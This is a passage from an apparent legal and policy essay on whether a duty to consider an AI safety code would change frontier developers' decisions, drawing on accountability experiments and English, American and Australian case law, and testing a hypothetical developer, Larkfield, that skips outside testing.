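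Comparing people who must justify their process with people who must justify their results also doesn't show whether the first requirement helps or the second hurts. Two later experiments in Berlin and Basel included people who did not have to explain anything. The participants, 144 in the first and 110 in the second, learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as their legs and wings. Some had to explain 20 of their 250 practice judgements well enough for another person to reproduce them. Explaining did not improve accuracy in either the complex or the simple version of the task. People were slightly less confident immediately after explaining a judgement. Those who wrote better explanations were no more accurate than those who wrote worse ones.

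A much longer experiment was part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Over ten months in 2014 and 2015, 1,850 people forecast events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. They all received the same training in forecasting. The organisers then judged one group on its reasoning and effort, another on its accuracy, and a third on both equally.

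The pooled forecasts scored 0.33 for the group judged on process, 0.28 for the group judged on accuracy and 0.30 for the mixed group, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The gap between process and accuracy grew over time. Among individual forecasters the gap was much smaller, and on one of two measures it was not statistically significant. The process group wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts after seeing 10.6 per cent of them, compared with 8.2 per cent of the accuracy group's. But readers who changed their forecasts gained no more accuracy from the process group's explanations than from the other groups'.

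These results count against relying solely on a duty to consider, though less than they first appear. The forecasters could learn from results because they received clear answers to dozens of questions. A developer cannot learn about catastrophic harm that way, and letting it try would be reckless. Before release, the only available check may be on the developer's decision process. The mixed group performed well, which is a reason to combine that check with some responsibility for results.

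### When people only improve their excuses

An experiment at the University of Turku dealt more directly with self-interest. In it, 216 people played a game in groups of three. Two players could send points, worth real money, to a third, and the experimenters tripled whatever they sent. The third player then chose how much to return. In some sessions this player had to write a justification for the other two to read. In others the senders could pay to fine the third player, and some sessions combined both.

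The average amount returned to each sender was 8.0 points with neither fines nor justification, 9.1 with fines alone, 9.8 with justification alone and 11.7 with both. This is weak evidence for combining justification with fines. In the first round, the effect of justification on the amount returned narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much the players had received.

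The threat of a fine had a clearer effect on what people wrote. Some players openly said that they had kept the money out of self-interest when there were no fines, but nobody said so when there were. The stated reason matched the player's actual decision in only 55 per cent of cases with fines, compared with 67 per cent without them, although this difference also narrowly missed significance. Larkfield's managers might likewise remove the rival's launch date from their record but still base their decision on it.

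However, the senders could see both the reason and the decision, and they imposed heavier fines when the two did not match. A reader with only Larkfield's page could not make that comparison. Having to justify a decision is therefore most likely to improve it when people have not yet made up their minds and expect an informed reader to check what they do as well as what they say. It is most likely to produce a better excuse when the decision has already been made and the reader will see only the explanation.

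### From the laboratory to a company board

The review *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covered 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. It found that accountability had many desirable effects on individuals but warned that the findings do not always carry over to public administration. They may carry over even less well to the board of an AI company. Most participants made low-stakes decisions alone in a single session and explained them themselves, whereas directors decide as a group, may have fortunes at stake, and can ask a lawyer to write the explanation. Experimenters also usually know the right answer, but perhaps nobody knows whether a new model is safe.

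Experiments with professionals narrow the gap a little. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, reports that accountability helped professional regulators recall information accurately and avoid giving too much weight to what they had read last. Schillemans and Aleksovska studied the decisions of administrative leaders in Denmark and concluded that accountability can influence people even without punishment, partly through their relationship with whoever holds them to account. A regulator that frontier developers respected might therefore have some influence on them without fines.

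*Do the Right Thing* gives a less encouraging result from the private sector, based on a simulated meeting in which advertising agency staff discussed an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and it could make them favour whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to. A manager at a frontier developer is likely to feel answerable to investors and the chief executive as well as any regulator. A duty to consider safety codes adds another audience without removing the others, who may have more influence over the manager's career.

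### Predictions for the field evidence

Real duties on public bodies and companies offer a way to test these ideas. Three predictions follow.

1. A duty to consider should have more effect when it applies early. If an organisation assesses a plan after announcing it, the assessment should rarely lead to changes. If the assessment comes first, changes should be more common.
2. Almost any duty should produce more paperwork, but substantive change should be concentrated where an informed outsider reads the record, compares it with what the organisation did, and can act on the difference.
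3. Companies should adopt cheap recommendations, such as publishing a policy or naming a responsible officer, much more readily than those that delay a product or reduce revenue. Competition should widen this gap. If companies under a bare duty regularly gave up profitable launches with nobody checking, the theory of symbolic compliance would be in trouble.

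## How courts decide whether a code was properly considered

When someone challenges a public body for departing from a code, a judge reads the body's reasons, compares them with what it did and can set its decision aside. Judging by the experimental evidence, a duty to consider changes nothing without an informed outsider of roughly this kind. In some cases English judges have examined a body's reasons for departing from a code, and in others, mostly about equality law, they have examined how the body reached its decision. These cases concern public bodies, and whether the same tests would apply to a private company is a separate question.

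### Reasons for departing from a code

Staff at Ashworth, a high-security psychiatric hospital in England, sometimes seclude dangerous patients, confining them in a room to protect other people. An official code of practice under the Mental Health Act 1983 recommended that a doctor review each seclusion every four hours. Ashworth's policy provided for several reviews on the first day, two a day until the seventh day and then three a week, where the code recommended 42. Munjaz, a patient whom the hospital had once secluded for 18 days, argued that the policy was unlawful. His claim led to the House of Lords' decision in *R (on the application of Munjaz) v Mersey Care NHS Trust* (2005), the main English authority on codes of this kind.

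Lord Bingham held that the code was guidance, so the hospital did not have to follow it. But he called it "much more than mere advice". The minister had consulted widely before issuing it, Parliament could have rejected it, and it protected people who could not easily protect themselves. A hospital had to consider it with great care and could depart from it only for cogent reasons, which a court should scrutinise as closely as the importance of the subject required.

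Ashworth still won. Its doctors and senior nurses explained in long witness statements why the recommendation did not suit their patients. The code covered mental hospitals in general and did not address the special problems of high-security ones or patients who needed seclusion for more than a few days. In Ashworth's experience, the condition of such patients changed slowly, and it was unsafe to trust an apparent improvement until it had lasted. The hospital also kept other checks. A nurse recorded an observation every 15 minutes, and two nurses reviewed the seclusion every two hours. Many eminent specialists disagreed with the policy, but Lord Bingham said it was not for courts to settle debates about professional practice.

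The judges disagreed about whether a body could depart from a code through a general policy. The Court of Appeal had ruled that a hospital could depart from the code for a particular patient or a well-defined group of patients, but could not adopt a different rule for everyone past an arbitrary number of days. Lord Bingham thought this gave the code more weight than Parliament had. Lord Steyn dissented and would have kept the stricter rule. This would matter for an AI safety code, because a developer is more likely to adopt a standing policy on outside testing than to argue the question again for each model. The majority's approach would allow a standing policy that departed from the code, if the developer's reasons were cogent.

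Courts do not demand cogent reasons for every departure from guidance. The London Oratory, an oversubscribed Catholic state school, had to "have regard" to its diocese's admissions guidance. Under that guidance, attendance at Mass was the only acceptable test of whether a family practised its faith, but the school also gave credit for early baptism and service to the Church. An official adjudicator decided that the school could not have had regard to the guidance, partly because its reasons for departing from it were not "compelling".

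In the High Court's *R (Governing Body of the Oratory School) v The Schools Adjudicator* (2015), Mr Justice Cobb held that this test was too strict for guidance that the diocese had issued without consultation and Parliament had never approved. To depart from it, the school did not need "compelling" or even "cogent" reasons, only "clear reasons" that were objectively proper or legitimate. But he rejected the school's argument that it merely had to look at the guidance. The school had to engage with the guidance, not pay it lip service, and it needed evidence to support its departure. It did not have to write its reasons down, though he thought that preferable. He left open whether the school's reasons met his test.

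A document's formal status is not decisive either. Newham, a London borough, laid textured paving for visually impaired pedestrians to a lower standard than the transport department recommended. The department's guidance had no statutory basis, but the Legal Action Group's *R (Mohammed Mohsan Ali) v Newham LBC* explains that the judge still required cogent reasons for departing from it, because it was national, expert and clearly meant to produce uniform paving. Newham's reasons were not good enough. Goudie's *Departure from Policy* (2025) summarises a Court of Appeal ruling in a case brought by the Duke of Sussex. Under that ruling, when a public body departs from its own policy, the court considers how formal the policy is and how much deference the decision-maker's expertise deserves, both of which are matters of degree.

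Courts would probably require a developer to give cogent reasons for departing from an AI safety code that Parliament had approved after consultation. The developer could reply that the science behind the code was immature, as the UK government conceded about AI evaluation in 2023. That would be a respectable argument against a particular test if the developer could show that the test did not work or that its own was better. Disagreement alone would not be enough. The Legal Action Group's *Introduction and principles* defines a cogent reason as usually meaning exceptional circumstances or local factors that the guidance did not contemplate, and adds that a body that departs from guidance simply because it disagrees will usually have acted unlawfully.

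One weakness in this approach, according to the same text, is that courts have sometimes let a public body defend its departure from a code with reasons it gave only after litigation began. Where courts allow this, the body's lawyers can supply the thinking that its managers left out.

### Timing, rigour and an open mind

Judges have been stricter about timing under the public sector equality duty. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between different groups. Authorities must therefore consider a set of aims rather than a document.

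Many of the principles come from *Brown v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, a 2008 case about post office closures and disabled customers, which arose under an earlier disability duty. According to a digest of the case, the decision-maker must fulfil the duty before and at the time of considering a policy, so an assessment written afterwards to defend the policy comes too late. It must do so "in substance, with rigour, and with an open mind". It cannot delegate the duty, which continues after the decision. Keeping records is good practice. The timing rule fits the experiments in which people who had already taken a position mostly looked for reasons they were right.

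In 2012 two students, Hurley and Moore, challenged the rise in the maximum university tuition fee in England to £9,000 a year. Lord Justice Elias accepted that a public body must be properly informed before it decides, and must obtain relevant material it lacks. He also let the body decide how much weight to give the equality aims, as long as it has focused on them properly and conscientiously.

Both ideas featured in the dispute over the Independent Living Fund, which paid for personal assistance for about 18,000 severely disabled people, typically at £450 to £500 a week. The minister for disabled people decided to close the fund in December 2012, but the Court of Appeal quashed her decision in *Bracking* the following November. *Aspinall, Pepper & Ors v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2014), the High Court's judgment in the follow-up case, describes the appeal judges' reasoning.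 All three found no evidence that anyone had drawn the minister's attention to her legal duty. Two also thought that her officials' papers had failed to convey disabled people's warning in the consultation that many might no longer be able to live independently.

Lord Justice Elias disagreed on the second point. He was willing to infer that a minister who held that job and had met many of the affected groups knew how serious the consequences would be. The majority wanted evidence, and Lord Justice McCombe warned that a body which could not show a structured attempt to deal with equality issues was likely to be "in difficulties" in court. In practice, this rewards good record-keeping. It also puts pressure on the officials who brief the minister, because they must inquire rigorously and not simply tell her what they think she wants to hear. The same problem can arise in a company when a safety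 team's warnings are reduced to a reassuring sentence in the board's papers.

### Facial recognition and the duty to inquire

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events. Cameras picked out the faces of people passing by, and software compared them with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. If the software found a match, it alerted an operator, who decided whether officers should intervene. If it found no match, it deleted the image almost immediately. The police may have scanned about 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people not on any watchlist.

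Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, was near the cameras twice, once on a shopping street and once at a defence exhibition. He lost in the High Court in 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds of appeal, including the one on the equality duty, according to its own summary of *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

Bridges argued that the police had never properly tried to find out whether the software was biased, though he did not claim that it was. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, gave evidence that facial recognition programs can make more mistakes with some groups than with others, depending on the faces used to train them. He could not say whether this program did, because the manufacturer kept its training data secret. The police had carried out an equality assessment in April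 2017, before they began trialling the software, and had not updated it.

The High Court had thought the complaint unreal because nobody had shown a specific reason to suspect this program of bias. The Court of Appeal said this "put the cart before the horse". The duty was meant to stop an authority from inadvertently overlooking information it should take into account, and waiting for proof of bias before looking for it would defeat that purpose.

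The police offered several answers, but the judges found none sufficient. The police pointed out that a human operator checked every match, but people also make mistakes in identifying faces, and the police could not learn whether the software was biased by checking individual matches. They also pointed out that the system was only a trial, but the judges thought it was, if anything, more important to gather information before or during a trial.

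A police officer had also reviewed 290 alerts and concluded that he had seen no bias. He found 82 correct and 208 false. Among men, 66 per cent of alerts were false, compared with 82 per cent among women. He attributed the difference partly to two women on the watchlist whose features were so generic that they matched many faces. Of the false alerts, 98.5 per cent concerned people he classed as white north European.

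The figures could not support that conclusion, because he did not know who had walked past the cameras without causing an alert. Suppose a camera scans 900 white people and 100 black people and wrongly flags nine from each group. A black passer-by is then nine times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The police could not obtain the missing totals because they deleted the images to protect privacy. The judges accepted this explanation but said the software might still have a built-in bias, which "needs to be tested".

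A manager from the supplier's group of companies said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. He called the details commercially sensitive and would not release them. The court did not decide whether he or Jain was right. It noted that the police had obtained his statement only in response to the lawsuit and had never satisfied themselves about bias, "either directly or by way of independent verification". The supplier's secrecy might be understandable, but it did not relieve the police of their duty, which they could not delegate.

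The police lost because they had not done all that they reasonably could, even though there was no clear evidence that the software was biased. The reasoning was that an authority must consider risks, cannot consider those it knows nothing about, and so must take reasonable steps to learn about them. *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) describes the underlying dilemma as how to divide the burden of testing an algorithm between the government and the person the algorithm affects. The judges put much of that burden on the government, which is better placed to carry it.

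The judgment does not imply that every duty to consider a safety code would oblige a developer to test its models. The police had to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, which they could not do without learning something about their software. A duty to have regard to a code is easier to satisfy, because the code is a document that anyone can read. Public bodies do have a general duty to take reasonable steps to inform themselves, but courts usually let the body decide how much to inquire unless its choice was irrational. A legislature that wanted a more demanding duty could require developers to have due regard to the need to prevent catastrophic harm, and use the code to explain how.

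The case also shows how little a vague code can achieve. South Wales Police had a statutory duty to have regard to a code of practice on surveillance cameras. But on another of Bridges's grounds, the judges held that the law, the code and the force's policies together gave officers no clear guidance on where they could use the system or whom they could put on a watchlist.

### How much inquiry is enough

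After the Court of Appeal quashed the closure of the Independent Living Fund, a new minister reconsidered it. This time officials reviewed all the consultation responses and gave him direct quotations from fund users. They told him that most users would probably have their funding changed or reduced. They also considered studying 15 to 20 users in detail, but analysts estimated that this would take three to four months and might not produce better evidence than the consultation. The official in charge decided not to commission the study.

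The minister closed the fund again, and the claimants argued that he still knew too little about how many people would lose their independence. Mrs Justice Andrews dismissed their claim. The High Court explained that a body with enough information does not need to collect more, even if more would leave it better informed. But the court decides for itself whether the body had enough, so a reasonable but mistaken belief that it did is no defence. Unlike South Wales Police, who did not know whether their software treated people equally, the minister knew broadly how the closure would affect people.

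The judge relied partly on an earlier case in which a charity, the Zacchaeus 2000 Trust, challenged a limit on increases in housing benefit. The government had not estimated how the losses would fall on different groups, because that depended on unknowns such as how landlords would respond. The Court of Appeal found no breach. Lord Justice Sullivan said that in almost every case an authority could have considered some factor in more detail, and he agreed that judges were not there to run a drafting competition. The government also defeated an equality-duty challenge to the "bedroom tax", a cut in housing benefit for tenants with spare bedrooms. According to the Legal Action Group's *R (MA) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the minister knew of the risks to disabled people and of his legal duties, and had met those duties in substance.

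In *R (TTT) v Michaela Community Schools Trust* (2024), the High Court rejected a more recent equality-duty claim against a strict secular school in north-west London where about half of the 700 pupils are Muslim. The school's governors banned prayer rituals in May 2023, two months after the headteacher had introduced a temporary ban. A pupil who wanted to pray for part of her lunch break argued, among other things, that the school had not had due regard to equality. The school submitted four witness statements from the headteacher but none from a governor. After *Bracking*, a lawyer might have expected the lack of evidence from the governors who made the decision to cause the school more trouble.

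Judges therefore differ in how much they will infer from limited evidence, and even a careful body cannot be certain of winning. But a body has a good chance, whatever it then decides, if it identifies the main risk, gathers some real information about it and presents this plainly to the decision-maker.

### What a court can order

The Court of Appeal granted Bridges a declaration, which is a formal statement of the law, that the police had failed to comply with the equality duty on both dates and "on an ongoing basis". It did not prohibit them from using facial recognition. The parties had agreed that a declaration was the only remedy required. Professional Security reported that the senior officer responsible for facial recognition nationally said nothing in the judgment fundamentally undermined its use.

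The tuition fees case had ended similarly. The judges found that the government had not given the equality duties the rigorous attention they required, but declined to quash the regulations because universities and students had already made plans based on the new fees.

Quashing a decision has more effect, but it may only delay the outcome. The government originally planned to close the Independent Living Fund on 31 March 2015. The claimants challenged that decision and won one of the strongest equality-duty judgments in English law. The government then spent about three and a half months reconsidering and set a new closing date of 30 June 2015, three months later than the original.

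Since 2015, judges have also had to apply a rule against granting a remedy where it is highly likely that the outcome would have been the same. The rule makes a duty to consider harder to enforce, because a body can usually say that it would have made the same decision after more thought. The Legal Action Group describes cases from the rule's first year or so. In one, Mr Justice Holman refused to declare that a minister had breached the equality duty, but remarked that his judgment was itself a declaration of the breach. Another judge suggested that the rule might apply only to technical flaws. In a case about highly vulnerable children, Mrs Justice Laing found it hard to be sure that a council would have made the same decision again, and she would in any event have found an exceptional public interest in granting a remedy. Judges sometimes also expect the body to provide a witness statement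 to prove that its decision would have been the same.

This makes the rule less damaging, because a body that failed to investigate a risk may struggle to prove what it would have done with information it never had.

### American and Australian tests

The US National Environmental Policy Act creates a much-litigated duty to consider, requiring federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement before taking major actions that would significantly affect the environment. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), opponents of a ski resort in Washington State argued that the Forest Service should have had a complete plan to limit the resort's harm, including to a herd of mule deer. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The agency had to discuss ways of reducing the harm but did not have to adopt any of them. Once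 it had followed the procedure, it could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer in the herd.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court narrowed the room to argue about how well informed an agency must be under the National Environmental Policy Act. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway from the oil fields of north-eastern Utah after producing an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court set the approval aside because the board had not sufficiently examined the effects of the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed. It called the Act purely procedural and told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what to examine and in how much detail. It added that a court need not overturn a project's approval because of a deficient statement unless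 there is reason to believe the agency might have rejected the project after a fuller study.

An English judge applying *Bridges* asks whether the authority took reasonable steps to inform itself, while an American judge after *Seven County* largely lets the agency decide how to investigate. However, the American procedure produces a long public document that other agencies and the public can comment on before the decision. An English body with a duty to have regard to a code may produce no such document.

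Australian judges have focused on the decision-maker's own thinking. In the early 1990s a developer wanted to build a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia, and a group of Aboriginal women objected that it would damage a sacred place. Robert Tickner, the federal minister for Aboriginal affairs, banned the bridge for 25 years. The law required him to consider a report and the representations attached to it. Some of these contained secret knowledge that, by custom, only women could read, so he had a female adviser read them for him. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), the Federal Court held that this did not meet the requirement, because considering a document involved "an active intellectual process" that the minister had to carry out himself.

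The phrase became popular with claimants, and judges began to worry that it let courts overturn decisions they disliked by calling the reasoning insufficiently active. The High Court of Australia addressed this concern in *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022). The government had cancelled a refugee's visa after a criminal conviction, and he argued that he would be in danger if returned to his country of origin. The official declined to weigh this danger because the man could still apply for a protection visa, and the question would arise in that application. A majority of the High Court upheld the decision. The majority said that an official must read, identify, understand and evaluate what people submit, but decides how much weight to give it, and that courts must not use labels such as "active intellectual process" to review the merits of a decision.

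### Larkfield as a public body

Suppose Larkfield were a state laboratory with a statutory duty to have regard to the safety code. The other facts are the same: a one-page record, no outside testing and a rival about to launch.

If Parliament had approved the code after consultation, an English court would probably require cogent reasons for departing from it, and Larkfield would probably lose. Ashworth explained why frequent medical reviews did not suit its patients, and it kept other checks. Larkfield cited a rival's launch date, which has no bearing on whether the testing would be useful. The code's drafters would also have foreseen that developers would be in a hurry to release. Larkfield would have a stronger case if its page said that no qualified testers were available and that a separate internal team had repeated the most important tests.

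If the code had a lower status, Larkfield would need only a clear and proper reason. Its reason is clear, but whether it is proper depends on the purposes for which Parliament set up the laboratory. Keeping ahead of a competitor might be a legitimate aim for a body with a duty to promote British industry, but hardly for one with a duty to protect the public.

Larkfield would fare better in some respects under the equality-duty principles. Its managers considered the matter before the release, and a court would let them decide how much weight to give the rival. But if they had already promised a launch date, a claimant could argue that their minds were closed. One page might also be too little to show they understood what could go wrong.

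*Bridges* would be the hardest case for Larkfield to answer, assuming that the duty required attention to the risk itself as well as to the code. The judges would want to know what Larkfield had done to find out whether its model was dangerous. Outside testing is one of the main ways to learn about the risk, so a developer that rejects it needs another way. Good internal tests might be enough. Without them, Larkfield would be in much the same position as South Wales Police, and it could not defend itself by showing that the model had harmed nobody.

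| Test | What the court would examine | Likely result for Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| English, code approved by Parliament | Whether the reasons for departing are cogent | Loses |
| English, guidance of lower status | Whether the reasons are clear and proper | Uncertain; depends on the laboratory's statutory purposes |
| English equality-duty principles | Whether managers thought rigorously, in time and with open minds | Uncertain; wins if the page shows they understood the risk |
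| English duty to inquire | Whether Larkfield took reasonable steps to learn about the risk | Loses, unless its internal tests were good |
| American environmental review | Whether a detailed statement describes the consequences | Loses on a single page; wins with a full and candid statement |
| Australian "active intellectual process" | Whether the managers themselves read, understood and evaluated the code | Probably wins |

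A victory for the claimant might not change much. If the managers misunderstood part of the code, Larkfield could argue that it would have released the model anyway because of the rival's launch, and the judge might have to refuse a remedy. That argument is weaker if the managers failed to investigate, because nobody can say what the tests would have found, and an alarming result might have stopped the release. The judge could then quash the decision to release the model, but that would not retrieve copies of the weights if Larkfield had already published them.

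## Enforcing the duty against a private company

An English court would probably have ruled against Larkfield if it had been a state laboratory, but as a private company it might never have to appear in court. The tests on reasons, timing and inquiry come from judicial review, and a judge would apply them to a private developer only if releasing an AI model counted as a public function or if a statute required it.

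### Who could take a developer to court?

The leading English case on private bodies and judicial review is *Datafin*, which the Court of Appeal decided in December 1986. The Panel on Take-overs and Mergers wrote and policed the City of London's rules on takeover bids, although no statute had given it any powers. The court held that it could still review the Panel's decisions. It considered the nature of the Panel's work as well as the source of its power, and found that the Panel was regulating an important market with the government's support. Datafin, the bidder that complained, lost because the Panel had done nothing unlawful.

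A claimant could argue that a frontier developer is in a similar position, since governments rely on it to test its own models for dangers to the public. But the Panel governed other companies, whereas a developer decides about its own product. Drug manufacturers also make decisions on which lives depend, and people who object usually seek judicial review of the regulator, not the manufacturer. An industry body that enforced a safety code against its members would be a better candidate for judicial review than the members.

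Someone injured by a model could try suing for breach of statutory duty. English courts award damages for such a breach only if Parliament intended them to, and they usually look for signs that the statute protects a limited class of people, such as factory workers, rather than the public at large. A duty meant to prevent catastrophes protects everybody, so it would probably fail this test unless the statute expressly created a right to sue. The claimant would also have to prove that the breach caused the injury, which would be as hard as it would have been for California's Attorney General under SB 1047.

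If Parliament named no enforcer either, Larkfield could never read the code and face no legal consequence. But Parliament has already imposed duties to consider on company directors, private investigators, paid carers and internet companies, with a different means of enforcement for each.

### Company directors and *ClientEarth v Shell*

Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a director to act in the way he or she considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. In doing so, the director must have regard to matters including the long-term consequences of a decision, the interests of employees, and the company's impact on the community and the environment.

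Directors owe this duty to the company, so an employee or a neighbour cannot sue them for breaching it. The board normally decides whether the company sues, and directors are unlikely to sue themselves. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative claim, but needs a judge's permission to continue it.

ClientEarth, an environmental law charity with 27 shares in Shell, went to court in 2023, accusing all eleven of Shell's directors of mismanaging the financial risk that climate change posed to the company. The directors had adopted a strategy to reach net zero emissions by 2050. ClientEarth objected that Shell had no interim target for cutting the absolute emissions from customers' use of its products, was investing in new oil and gas projects, and relied too much on carbon capture and offsets. It also alleged that the directors had no plan for obeying a Dutch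 court order, then in force, to cut the group's net emissions by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. ClientEarth wanted a declaration that the directors had breached their duties and an injunction making them adopt a lawful strategy and comply with the Dutch order.

In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc* (2023), Mr Justice Trower refused permission twice, first on the papers in May and then after a hearing in July. ClientEarth had argued that directors of a company such as Shell must give climate risk "appropriate weight". The judge held that section 172 leaves the weight of each consideration to the directors. He quoted an earlier ruling that the weighing is "essentially a commercial decision", which courts are ill-equipped to take except in a clear case. Shell's board had to balance climate risk against many other considerations, and ClientEarth had discussed only climate risk, so it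 could not show that the directors had balanced them wrongly.

This test is more lenient than judicial review. If a public body makes an irrational decision, a court can overturn it on that ground alone. A director complies with section 172 by honestly believing that the decision would benefit the company. Irrationality may be evidence of bad faith, but an honest mistake is not a breach of that section, even if it is unreasonable. Section 174 separately requires directors to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. To rely on that duty, ClientEarth had to show that Shell's approach fell outside the range of decisions reasonably open to the board.

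It did not have the evidence. Its main witness was one of its own lawyers, who acknowledged that he had no expertise in climate science, energy prices or accounting. Trower thought that such a serious allegation needed expert evidence, and he saw no proof of a universally accepted method for reaching Shell's targets. A claimant against an AI developer would face a similar problem, because it is hard to prove that no reasonable board would have chosen the company's method as long as experts disagree about how to test a model.

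ClientEarth accepted that Shell had climate policies and targets but called them unreasonable. Mr Justice Trower thought the existence of these policies was inconsistent with any suggestion that the directors had failed to consider the matter. On that reasoning, if the duty were only to consider safety, a published safety framework would be strong evidence that a developer's directors had done so, even if the framework was weak.

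The judge also objected to the remedies. He considered an injunction to adopt a strategy that complied with the directors' duties too vague to enforce, and judges avoid orders that need constant supervision. He thought a declaration would have no practical effect, and that shareholders could criticise the board by voting. By contrast, the Court of Appeal had given Edward Bridges a declaration against South Wales Police three years earlier.

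Finally, Trower inferred from ClientEarth's 27 shares that its real aim was to advance its own views on climate policy, which counted against granting permission. The shareholders who supported the claim held about 0.17 per cent of Shell's shares. At the 2022 annual meeting, 80 per cent of the votes had backed the company's progress on its strategy.

Fasken's *UK Court of Appeal Declines to Hear ClientEarth's Appeal* (2023) reports that the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal that November without an oral hearing. ClientEarth's *Court fails to engage with key climate risk arguments* (2023) complained that the High Court had dismissed the claim without considering its merits. The case ended before a full hearing, but the judge examined ClientEarth's evidence in detail. His reasons about weighing and remedies would also be a problem for a claimant with more shares and better experts.

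Section 172 is more useful against deceit. In *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others v Costa* (2026), the UK Supreme Court considered the conduct of Francesco Costa, a company chairman with sole charge of selling the business. The company and its investors had agreed to work towards a sale by the end of 2019. Costa thought a later sale would fetch more, so he secretly delayed it and misled his fellow directors. The pandemic then ended the prospect of a profitable sale. The court held that section 172 requires directors to act as well as think in good faith, and it upheld an order that Costa buy out a minority shareholder at the 2019 value.

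An executive at an AI company who hid a safety team's warning from the board to protect a launch date might well breach section 172, particularly if the board had resolved to test before launching. A board that heard the warning and launched anyway probably would not, because the UK Supreme Court has reaffirmed that judges do not second-guess directors' honest business decisions.

### Investigators, carers and internet companies

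Codes of practice made under the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* tell police officers how to do tasks such as questioning suspects. Section 67(9) requires other people "charged with the duty of investigating offences" to have regard to the codes, and this includes some private investigators. In 1993, in *Joy v Federation Against Copyright Theft*, the High Court applied the codes to an anti-piracy body's investigators, although they were in effect private individuals. A digest of *Regina v Dhorajiwala* describes a Court of Appeal ruling that whether a store detective has the duty depends on the facts, including the terms of the contract with the store.

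Ignoring a code does not by itself make an investigator liable to civil or criminal proceedings. But at the suspect's trial, the judge may take the breach into account and exclude a confession or other evidence. An employer that wants a conviction and expects a trial therefore has a reason to make its investigators follow the code.

The Post Office scandal shows how that check can fail. The Post Office, a state-owned company, prosecuted many of its branch managers over losses that existed only because of errors in Horizon, its accounting system. Atkinson's *Expert Report Volume 1*, written for the public inquiry, examines how far several codes applied to private investigators and prosecutors. One of them, issued under a 1996 statute, says investigators should pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry. Investigators outside the police must have regard to it.

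According to evidence published by UK Parliament, Post Office investigators and prosecutors "routinely ignored" their duty to pursue such inquiries, and company policy barred investigators from considering Horizon as the cause of a shortfall. The Post Office routinely offered to drop theft charges against people who pleaded guilty to false accounting, repaid the money and did not mention problems with Horizon. When a branch manager accepted, there was no trial at which a judge might have examined the investigation.

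Paid carers have a similar duty under section 42 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Anyone who acts professionally or for pay in relation to a person who lacks mental capacity must have regard to any relevant code. Housing LIN's *Mental Capacity Act and Code of Practice* explains that paid staff have no legal duty to comply with the code but should do so unless they have good reasons not to. Section 42 sets no fine and names no enforcer, though a court must take a failure to comply into account if it is relevant to a case. Most care workers also have an employer who can discipline them for ignoring the code. Only shareholders have that kind of power over a frontier developer's board, and they may be more eager than the board to launch a model.

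The Online Safety Act 2023 is the closest model for a frontier developer. When a social network or similar service chooses its safety measures, it must have "particular regard" to the importance of protecting users' freedom of expression within the law. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company that departs from Ofcom's codes must record which measures it did not take, what it did instead and how that satisfies its legal duties.

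Ofcom therefore has a document to inspect and can threaten a serious penalty. But the Act does not say how much weight a company must give to free expression. Ofcom would find it much easier to punish a company that never considered free expression than one that considered it briefly.

### Free speech and compelled explanations in the United States

A legislature could try to solve this problem by requiring developers to explain their decisions. In the United States, however, the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel companies to speak.

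A 2022 California law required social media companies with revenues of at least $100 million to report to the state twice a year on how they moderated content. They had to state whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. A company that omitted or misrepresented required information risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day. X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued. A district judge refused to suspend the law because he regarded the reports as factual and uncontroversial commercial speech. Governments can compel such speech fairly easily.

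The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed his decision in September 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Smith accepted that a company's existing policies might be commercial speech, but held that its "opinions about and reasons for those policies" were not. The reports were not advertisements, the companies had no economic motive to write them, and they conveyed opinions on politically fraught subjects. California therefore had to satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a law that restricts speech no more than necessary, and the state did not argue that it could.

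The state argued that the law was only a transparency measure and did not force any company to adopt a policy. Smith thought neither point settled the matter. He suggested that California might have asked companies whether they moderated certain categories without making them define the categories, or asked for a sample of removed posts without the reasons for removing them. He did not decide whether those alternatives would be constitutional.

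A comply-or-explain rule for AI safety would require a company to give reasons for its policies, which is the kind of speech the court protected. Such a rule also relies partly on embarrassment. X Corp. had complained that the reports California required would provoke public controversy and thereby pressure companies to change their policies, and Judge Smith took those effects into account.

California could reply that AI testing is a less political subject. Smith distinguished laws in Texas and Florida that required platforms to disclose how they moderated content but did not single out controversial categories. Whether a developer tested its model's ability to help make a nerve agent is a fact about a product. But the developer's views on what counts as harmful manipulation, another of the EU code's default risks, are much closer to a definition of disinformation.

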